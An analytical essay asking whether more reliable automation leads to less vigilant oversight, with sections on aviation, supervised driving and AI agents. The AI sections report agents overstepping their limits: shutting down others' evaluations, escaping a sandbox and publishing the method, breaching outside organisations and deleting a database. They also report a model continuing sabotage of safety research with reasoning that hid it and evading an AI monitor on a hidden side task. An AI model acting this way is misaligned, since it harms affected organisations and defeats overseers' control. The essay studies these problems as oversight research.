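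Automation and warning systems have also nearly eliminated some older kinds of accident. According to Airbus, the rate of fatal crashes in which a crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground fell by 94% over 20 years, and the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight fell by 72%. Fourth-generation aircraft had no fatal accidents of either kind in the ten years to 2025. Air France 447, a loss-of-control accident in a fourth-generation aircraft, happened before that period.

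Pilots also still catch many problems. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reports that aircraft malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of normal flights but were a factor in only 15% of the accidents it reviewed. If the rate on normal flights was the same in 2025, about seven million flights had a malfunction that year, while Airbus counted three fatal accidents.

These figures don't measure how often pilots miss malfunctions. Many malfunctions would have been harmless even if nobody had reacted, and the observers did not test what would have happened without a pilot. The group also found that organisations rarely record when pilots prevent an accident, whereas the usual records of AI agents' failures omit the ones nobody noticed.

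### What else made flying safer?

The same working group attributes the fall in accidents to more reliable engines, better procedures, realistic simulators, training in how crews work together, and the sharing of safety data, as well as to cockpit automation. In the United States, government and industry set up a joint safety team in 1998 to cut the fatality rate by 80% by 2007. The team reported an 83% reduction and attributed it to its safety programme, but there was no comparison group to show how far the rate would have fallen anyway.

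Judging by Airbus's figures, the switch to fourth-generation aircraft, the newest, probably doesn't explain most of the decline in fatal accidents. The rate fell from 0.39 per million flights in 2005 to 0.09 in 2025. If third-generation aircraft had made every flight in 2025, at their ten-year average rate of 0.14, the overall rate would still have been almost two-thirds lower than in 2005. The retirement of second-generation aircraft explains some of the decline. This comparison is rough because rates for single years vary a lot.

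Automation also includes devices with opposite effects on monitoring. An autopilot takes over a task and leaves the pilot to monitor it. A terrain warning system alerts pilots to a danger they may have overlooked, so a smaller share of their errors goes uncaught. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for this reason. Airbus reports that the share of flights with both a terrain warning system and a flight management computer grew from 68% to 99% over 20 years. Much of the fall in crashes into terrain may therefore be due to better monitoring by machines.

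All these changes happened together, and airlines automated more of the pilot's job while the equipment became more reliable. The accident record is strong evidence that any harm from complacency and lost skill was smaller than the combined benefit of everything that improved. It can't show that more reliable automation alone would have reduced accidents, or that complacency was harmless, since there might have been even fewer accidents if pilots had monitored the same aircraft better.

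### Do very safe systems reach a limit?

René Amalberti, a specialist in aviation safety, argued in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001) that methods which make a dangerous system safe may stop working once it is very safe. Organisations can find the causes of common accidents and remove them one at a time. Once accidents are extremely rare, they tend to come from combinations of small events that would not have seemed serious alone, so reports of minor incidents become poor predictors of the next disaster.

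According to Amalberti, organisations that keep adding rules and protections can make matters worse, because the system becomes more rigid and complicated and the people who run it have fewer small errors to learn from. He thought that risk levelled off at around 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one disaster per two million "safety units", and that no system combining people and machines had become safer than that.

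Commercial flying now appears to have passed it, if one flight counts as one unit. IATA's latest five-year average is one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. Amalberti's unit is loosely defined, so the comparison is open to some dispute, but safety could evidently still improve a lot after 2001, including in the years when cockpits became more automated.

His point about learning from rare events has held up better. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also found that the relationship between incidents and accidents is complex, and that reducing one risk can create another. It added that the low accident rate makes further safety measures harder to justify on cost-benefit grounds, which is the same reasoning as the threshold rule for checking, applied to a whole industry.

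### What aviation has that AI agents may lack

Airlines achieved this record under conditions that many users of AI agents do not share. Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer has to show regulators that catastrophic equipment failures are extremely improbable. A company can give a coding agent access to its database without any comparable test.

Aircraft also change slowly. The first fourth-generation airliner entered service in 1988, and 37 years later that generation made 59% of flights. This gave pilots and investigators time to learn how the systems behave and fail. AI developers may release several models in a year, so what users have learned about one agent's weaknesses may not apply to the next.

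An airliner has two trained pilots who take regular tests, whereas an agent's work may have a single reviewer with no training in how the agent fails. Pilots also have a much stronger reason to pay attention than most reviewers of an agent's work, because they are on board. If two people each missed 10% of failures independently, both would miss only 1%. But crew members share displays, fatigue and misunderstandings, so their mistakes are often related, and Asiana 214 crashed even though three pilots were in the cockpit.

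International rules require a state to investigate an airliner crash and publish a report, so that other airlines and manufacturers can fix the same fault. But IATA found that states had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as required, with regional rates from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States. By contrast, a company whose AI agent deletes its data can often keep the details private.

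A programmer can usually stop an AI agent, inspect its log and restore a backup, whereas a crew with a failing instrument has to keep flying. Developers can also rerun the task many times to see how often the failure recurs, which nobody could do with Air France 447. These advantages are smaller when the agent acts on live systems, because the damage may be done before anyone looks.

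## What happened when drivers were asked to supervise cars?

Drivers who supervise a car that steers itself look away from the road more than drivers who steer themselves, and in experiments many fail to step in when they have to. It is much less clear whether they crash more often.

A partially automated car steers, brakes and accelerates while a person in the driver's seat watches the road, ready to take over. SAE International, an engineering body, classes this as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). A driverless taxi, such as those Waymo runs on public roads, has nobody in the driver's seat, so its own failure rate has to be very low. If improving automation makes driving temporarily more dangerous, the danger should be greatest while a person still has to supervise but seldom has to intervene. The following invented figures show how that could happen.

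| Arrangement | Miles between situations where the car would crash without help | Share of these the supervisor misses | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person drives unaided | – | – | 1 million |
| Mediocre automation, alert supervisor | 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 2 million |
| Better automation, inattentive supervisor | 50,000 | 1 in 10 | 500,000 |
| Very good automation, no supervisor | 5 million | All | 5 million |

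The better of the two supervised cars needs help a fifth as often as the mediocre one, but its supervisor is 20 times as likely to miss each failure. As a result, it crashes four times as often as the mediocre car and twice as often as a person driving unaided.

### One failure after a faultless drive

In a 1999 experiment, twenty people rode in a simulated car on an automated highway. The automation then failed, and the car would come within 0.1 metres of the vehicle in front unless the driver took over the speed control. Only half did. With so few people, the true share of drivers who would take over could be from about 30% to 70%.

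Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested drivers in a real car on a track. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, describe the set-up for 76 of them. Each driver supervised the car for 30 minutes while it followed another at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat played the part of the automation. The car in front then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a rubbish bag or a stationary dummy car about three seconds ahead. The test car did not brake or give a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 39%) hit the object, although they were looking at it.

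The drivers knew that they might have to intervene. The researchers had told them that the car could not deal with some objects in its lane, and reminded them to watch the road whenever they looked away too long or too often. Some drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this made no difference to how they responded. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. These drivers saw the problem but did not prevent the crash, like the pilots who noticed a faulty instrument but mishandled it.

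Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. But they rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers, and high trust may not have caused all the late reactions.

These experiments show that people can miss a large share of failures after only a short faultless drive. Neither experiment compared a more reliable car with a less reliable one, so they do not show that this share rises with reliability. If drivers miss 28% of failures, a car that needed help less than 28% as often would leave fewer failures uncaught, even if its driver caught none of them.

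### Attention over weeks and months

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to study ten people who drove a Volvo with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist for a month. According to the corrected results in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), by the end of the month the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. This supports Bainbridge's remark about equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time, although the study was small and short.

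A later study of 29 Volvo drivers comes closer to testing what people do when the automation improves. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The first group drove with the original version, the second with better lane-centring, and the third with better lane-centring and new attention reminders. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted from the start, for more than 30% of the time it used the system. The researchers had not expected this immediate increase, according to *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*.

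People may have relaxed sooner because the car drove better. But the researchers also changed their recruitment for the third group, enrolling only people who did a lot of highway driving. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said he could not tell whether the software explained the differences.

The wider literature is mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partial automation with manual driving. Drivers using automation looked away from the road more, a medium-sized effect of about half a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). Some of those glances went to the instrument panel, which may be part of supervising the car, but drivers also looked more at other things away from the road.

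In simulators, automation increased other activities, such as using a phone, by about 0.76 standard deviations, but that estimate comes from only three samples. On real roads the increase was 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.29, so there may have been no increase. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that researchers had left null results unpublished, which would inflate the average. They found no overall difference in mental workload, although a common explanation for distraction is that supervising leaves drivers with too little to do.

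Even studies that followed drivers for a year disagree. In one that Vasta and Biondi include, a sample of 30 drivers did more visual or manual tasks while the automation was on, but a larger sample of 120 did not. Another study followed 19 drivers for up to a year and found that, with the automation on, they spent more time looking away from the road and were more likely to browse on their phones, but did not do more secondary tasks overall.

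All these studies measure attention, so they can only suggest what happens to the miss rate. A driver who looks away misses a failure only if the car needs help at that moment. Looking away on a straight, empty road may do no harm, and drivers normally choose when to switch the automation on.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

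The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her movement at each switch, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for a second, without alerting the operator, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car then sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gently. It was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

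Uber relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Investigators found that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg for all 5.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

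Earlier in the same trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to a failure when alerted to it, which supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Her experience gave her little reason to expect this failure. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. In the eighteen months before the crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two. Yet all those trips had not led Uber to correct a basic defect in the software.

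Uber had also reduced its own checks. Fortune (2019) reports that the company cut back to one operator per car less than five months before the crash. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the footage unless someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

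Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. An automatic backup might therefore have saved her without the operator's help.

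The NTSB blamed the crash on the operator's failure to watch the road, and named Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That may be right, but Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies here too, because the investigation cannot show how closely she would have watched a less reliable car. It is clearer that Uber relied on its operators to watch the road constantly and did little to check whether they did.

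### Do supervised cars crash more often?

Reagan said in 2020 that investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal crash involving partial automation whose investigation he had seen. Such investigations cover only crashes, so they leave out drives on which the driver was just as inattentive but didn't crash, as well as crashes that the automation prevented.

Insurance claims are better evidence because they cover many cars. In 2020, IIHS reported that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, may make driving safer, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane-centring. This comparison concerns how much of the driving is automated rather than how reliable the automation is. Lane-centring could do very little, or it could prevent some crashes while inattention causes about as many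 others. Claims data could also miss a modest effect in either direction, because they usually record whether a car has a feature, not whether the driver had switched it on.

The evidence for driverless cars is more favourable. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crashes over the 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers. The estimates covered the same places, types of road and types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. At intersections, they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo has an interest in the result and supplied the mileage itself, although the crash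 data come from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. The mileage is also too small for a useful comparison of deaths.

Several differences prevent a clean comparison between supervised and driverless cars:

- People use partial automation mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Comparing it with the average for all driving makes it look safer than it is. Highway crashes also happen at higher speeds, so they can do more damage.
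- Owners of cars with partial automation tend to have newer vehicles and may drive differently from the average person. Uber's operators were paid and trained, but had little of their own at stake beyond their jobs.
- A driverless taxi company can learn about even minor collisions from its cars' data. A carmaker may never hear about a crash in a customer's car, and ordinary drivers often don't report minor ones to the police.

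Driverless cars also have different sensors from partially automated ones and operate in different places, so they are not later versions of the same machine. A controlled test would run the same software on the same roads at several levels of reliability, with and without a supervisor.

There is therefore good evidence that people pay less attention when a car does more of the driving, but little evidence of a temporary rise in crashes. The third row of the invented table is realistic only if partial automation is more dangerous than manual driving, and the insurance claims show neither added benefit nor added harm. Waymo's results suggest that very reliable automation can do better than human drivers without supervision, but they can't show whether risk rose at some point while automation was becoming that reliable.

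### Cameras that watch the driver

To keep drivers attentive, many cars check whether their hands are on the wheel. In its other 2024 study, IIHS followed 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. At the time, the system checked attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel. The participants drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough.

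The drivers soon learned that nudging the wheel satisfied the sensor and stopped a reminder. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. If Tesla had counted only the escalations, it would have wrongly concluded that people were becoming more attentive.

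A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to satisfy in this way. An immediate warning from such a camera might have interrupted a lapse like the one in Tempe, where Uber's camera only recorded the driver. But Victor and colleagues' experiment suggests that such warnings have limits. A researcher watched each driver on video and triggered a reminder after repeated or long glances away, much as a camera-based system would. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, and 28% of the drivers still crashed.

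Cameras may be more useful for identifying drivers who are likely to miss a failure. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis of the same experiments, in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had spent little of the preceding half-hour looking at the road ahead. Slow responses to the reminders were another warning sign. A car could use these signs to switch the automation off for a driver before anything went wrong. But the researchers found these patterns by looking back at only 21 crashes, so someone would have to test whether the patterns predict crashes among other drivers.

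Another approach is to let the person drive while the machine watches for rare lapses. De Winter and co-workers designed simulator experiments in which an eye tracker detects that the driver is distracted and the automation takes control only when needed. The driver does not learn that the backup is active, which might prevent people from relying on it. Driving also keeps the person in practice.

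## Are AI agents failing less often but doing more harm when they fail?

Newer AI agents break rules less often in tests, but some of their recent failures have been serious. It is much harder to tell whether the average failure has become more harmful, because tests mostly measure how often agents misbehave, while incident reports mostly describe damage. The two also seldom cover the same agents doing the same work.

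### Do higher scores mean fewer serious failures?

Developers usually report an agent's success rate on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this average hides much of what users need to know. They measured four other properties, which they took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

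- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails, data arrives in a different format or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

Two agents with the same success rate can differ a lot in consistency. Suppose both succeed on half of their attempts, but one always completes the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. If s is the success rate on a task, the consistency score is the average of (2s − 1)² over all tasks, which is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. Only users of the first agent can learn which tasks it will fail and do those themselves.

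Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general office-style tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made tools fail a fifth of the time. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, so by "reliability" they mean more than a low failure rate.

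Over 24 months of releases, this score improved only slightly, even though the agents' success rates rose substantially. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request.

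The results on confidence were mixed. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they tend to be right about 80% of the time. But an agent that reports 90% confidence in everything and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence scores don't help a reviewer find the errors. The scores got better at separating successes from failures on the customer-service tasks, but they did not improve noticeably on the general tasks, where they got worse in some of the newest models.

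Rabanser and colleagues mainly found slow progress, but their safety results support the view that harmful failures have become less common. They left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. On safety, the newest models did markedly better than the old ones. They broke the airline's rules less often, and most of the violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

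A rising benchmark score is weak evidence for the same view, because a benchmark counts every failed task equally. In a single run of 165 tasks, deleting a user's files and giving an answer in the wrong format each lower the score by 0.6 percentage points. A developer could raise the score by 12 points by fixing 20 formatting errors, without fixing any destructive failures.

Weighting failures by severity helps only if the weights are realistic. Rabanser and colleagues give a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so a severe violation counts four times as much as a minor one. Suppose one agent commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks and another commits a severe violation in 1%. Multiplying frequency by weight gives 0.025 for the first agent and 0.01 for the second, so the second looks safer. But if a severe violation does a thousand times as much harm as a minor one, the second agent does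 100 times as much harm overall as the first.

The safety results have other limits. An AI model judged what counted as a violation, and 26 tasks are far too few to reveal a one-in-10,000 failure. An agent in a simulated airline office can also damage only what it has access to, so the study could hardly have found that failures were becoming more destructive.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend holding agents to a higher standard the more autonomy they have. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but not an acceptable replacement for that person. This advice is sensible as long as the reviewer catches most of the failures.

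### The mountain guide

Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest in alignment terms. This claim does not depend on the model failing more often. In the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places. The greater difficulty of the climbs can outweigh the guide's greater care.

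Anthropic gives three reasons why the same may be true of a more capable model:

- It can do more damage when it misunderstands a request or acts against its makers' intentions, especially if it is as good at cybersecurity as Mythos Preview.
- It often uses methods that an ordinary user finds harder to follow, so casual checking works less well.
- People can get more out of it by giving it more autonomy and more powerful access, which encourages them to oversee it less closely.

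In the terms used earlier, greater damage raises D, unfamiliar methods raise the miss rate m, and greater autonomy can raise both. Anthropic thinks the failure rate p went down. It also reports that because Mythos Preview was so reliable, its staff used the model more widely than earlier ones, often with more access and less human involvement.

The comparison covers guides and the clients who hire them. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, adds that unauthorised users could get hold of the model and cause a loss of control, deliberately or by accident. Better behaviour towards legitimate users would not necessarily prevent that.

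The clearest evidence that p fell comes from a test in which each model took over a half-finished job that was hard to complete without side effects, with little time and nobody to ask. Another AI model simulated the computer systems. Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3% of the time, and gave up too easily or did too little in another 0.5% of cases. Both figures were lower than those for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

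Anthropic also took real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and had both models continue from there. Mythos Preview was destructive less often, though how much less depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. Both models were destructive less than half of the time, even though every original session had turned destructive at that point. Whether an agent does damage can therefore depend partly on chance, which fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that agents are inconsistent.

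The low rates may not carry over to real work. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested that the model considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave more carefully. Anthropic also admits that its automated tests struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour occurred, and that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them.

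One outside test went against the general trend. The testers gave models a record in which an AI had already taken small steps to undermine safety research, and asked them to carry on. The later of two tested versions of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning and output disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The model never began such sabotage by itself, and real users may never create this situation. Still, the result supports Anthropic's worry that a more capable model's misbehaviour is harder to follow.

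The evidence for greater damage consists of incidents. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant ones while its staff used the model, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down everyone's similar evaluations at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it publicly posted code-related material it was preparing for a colleague. In a test, a simulated user asked it to break out of a secure environment, and it succeeded and then published details of its method without being asked.

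As at PocketOS, the damage from the shutdown depended on what the agent had access to.

Anthropic attributes the increase in incidents mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to slightly worse behaviour of this kind in the early versions. That seems to conflict with its statement that even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Perhaps they behaved better overall but were more reckless in this one way. If so, a higher rate of one kind of failure caused part of the extra risk, and the guide comparison explains only the rest.

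The claim that total risk rose is a judgement, not a calculation. The tests give some idea of how far the failure rate p fell, but a few dozen incidents are too few to estimate how much the amount of work, the miss rate and the damage per failure grew.

### How Anthropic rated later models

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Its method resembles multiplying p by m, since it separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic believed that the model's alignment and the company's monitoring had both improved since Opus 4.6, so the higher rating must have come mainly from the model's greater abilities and more autonomous use.

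Anthropic's rating covers only misaligned actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or escaping the company's control. It leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. If an agent wipes a customer's records because it misunderstood an instruction, the rating may not change, even though the mistake would matter to a business that uses the agent.

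The main ratings from 2026 are as follows.

| Date | Model | Behaviour compared with other Claude models | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Starting point for this comparison | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Best so far | Very low, but higher than before |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Slightly behind Mythos Preview | Very low |
| July | Opus 5 | No new concerning properties | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
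| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Low |

The rating for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. The rating for Fable 5 appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and the full wording of the rating for Opus 5 is in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

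Behaviour did not improve with every release. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, released in May, took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. But it placed Mythos 5, its next top model, slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment, and reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took destructive actions to finish a user's task.

Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it based the change on recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the incidents had made the company less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. If a company's tests gave it no reason to expect an incident, the incident is evidence that the tests predict behaviour less well than the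 company thought. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* therefore draws too sharp a distinction when it concludes that Anthropic raised the rating because of uncertainty and not because of new evidence.

Only the April rating clearly fits the pattern of a model that misbehaves less but is riskier. The August change reflects doubt about how well Anthropic understands its models, and that doubt would be justified whether their failures were becoming more or less frequent.

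The September assessment also reports a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without an AI monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both cases, against the weaker monitor that Anthropic used at the time. So Anthropic had improved its monitor about as much as the model had improved at avoiding it, and a company that kept the old monitor would have missed more of these side tasks.

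Anthropic is assessing its own products throughout. It designs most of the tests, often has its own models grade the results, and benefits commercially if customers believe its models are well aligned. Anthropic has a less obvious interest in calling a model its riskiest, though doing so also draws attention to how powerful the model is. Outside testers provide some check, but they don't always test the final product. The research company Andon Labs could test only an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which it found substantially more aggressive than Opus 4.6 in a simulated contest between businesses.

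### Incidents in 2026

Although the most serious incident of 2026 was much larger, most of the well-known accidents with agents involved one agent and one customer, as at PocketOS. Rabanser and colleagues mention two more from 2025: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation.

In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 took part in the attack.

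If the 1,200 agents had acted independently and each had a 1% chance of joining in, about 12 would have done so. The fact that 700 joined suggests either that nearly all of them were prone to this behaviour in the circumstances or that contact between them spread it. In the earlier example of linked failures, copies of a model failed together because they shared a weakness. Agents that can communicate may also fail together because one influences the rest, so separating them properly is itself a safeguard.

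OpenAI did not recognise the failure quickly, although one on this scale ought to be easy to notice. According to the company's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

Other incidents took longer to come to light. In June 2026, AI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Their developer learned of it in August and the public in September. According to the Anadolu news agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the first in April. The disclosure came at least three months after the first breach, though Anthropic may have known about it for part of that time.

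The kind of failure probably explains some of the difference. Someone who needs a deleted database soon finds it gone. But when an agent enters a system and leaves everything working, nobody has an obvious reason to look, and the user may see only a completed task. Such a failure can do more damage the longer it goes on, as happened during the 45-minute delay at Knight Capital.

When Anthropic's own controls lapsed, most of the delay in fixing the problem came before the company knew about it. The Next Web reports that an access path to several of Anthropic's models stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so a faster emergency stop would have saved at most 90 minutes, while earlier detection could have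 saved weeks. Although this was a failure of the company's safeguards and not of an agent, late detection can prolong an agent's failure in the same way.

These incidents are evidence that agents' failures can be large, shared and slow to be discovered. Judging whether people had become complacent requires a record of how closely they monitored the agents beforehand, as it does with air accidents.

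### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

Incident reports usually include only some of an agent's failures and leave out how many actions it took, so they don't show how often it fails. If Anthropic's "few dozen" incidents with Mythos Preview were 36, the rate would be one in about 280 sessions over 10,000 sessions, or one in about 280,000 over ten million. The first rate would be alarming in an agent with access to live systems, while the second might be better than a human employee's.

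Better monitoring can also make a safer agent look worse. Suppose an agent causes 100 incidents and its developer detects 20% of them. Its successor causes 50, and the developer detects 60%. Recorded incidents rise from 20 to 30, even though actual incidents halve. Anthropic improved its monitoring between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so comparing their recorded incidents would be a poor way to judge which model behaved worse.

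Incidents found in tests are also hard to generalize from, because an agent told to attack a practice target has far more opportunity to attack a real one than an agent booking flights does. The break-in at Hugging Face shows what a large group of agents can do under those conditions, but it is little help in estimating how often an ordinary agent would do anything similar. It is also unclear whether to count the break-in as one failure, by evaluation, or as about 700, by agent.

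Incidents that people find by chance, or because a victim complains, happen in real conditions, but nobody knows how many similar ones went unnoticed. If an agent's access to a Medicare portal can go undiscovered for two months, some shorter or less conspicuous intrusions may never be noticed.

A failure rate measured per response can understate how often whole tasks are affected. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks, or did something similar, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds of them. If one completion in 10,000 contained a workaround, and workarounds occurred independently, about 1% of tasks with 100 completions would contain at least one. The reported rate also includes only the cases that monitoring caught.

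Incident reports also exaggerate the average damage per failure, because people seldom report harmless mistakes. As agents spread, the worst failure each year would tend to become worse even if the typical failure stayed the same, because it would be the worst of a larger number of failures.

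## Are people checking AI agents less?

People approve fewer of an agent's actions in advance as they gain experience with it, and programmers review a smaller share of the code that agents help write. It is less clear whether people watch agents less closely while the agents work. People can stop approving individual commands and still read the finished work, or approve every command without reading any of them. The usage data also don't show what share of failures people miss.

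### Approval before an action

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

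This difference may exaggerate how much people change. Some new users may not have changed the default setting yet. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published the study, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more than most people from the start.

Giving up approvals matters only if people were using them to stop failures. Turning off the requests doesn't change the miss rate for someone who approves everything unread. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission requests, and many develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure does not prove that users are inattentive, because a perfectly careful user would also accept 93% of requests if only the other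 7% were bad. We would need to know how many of the accepted requests users should have refused.

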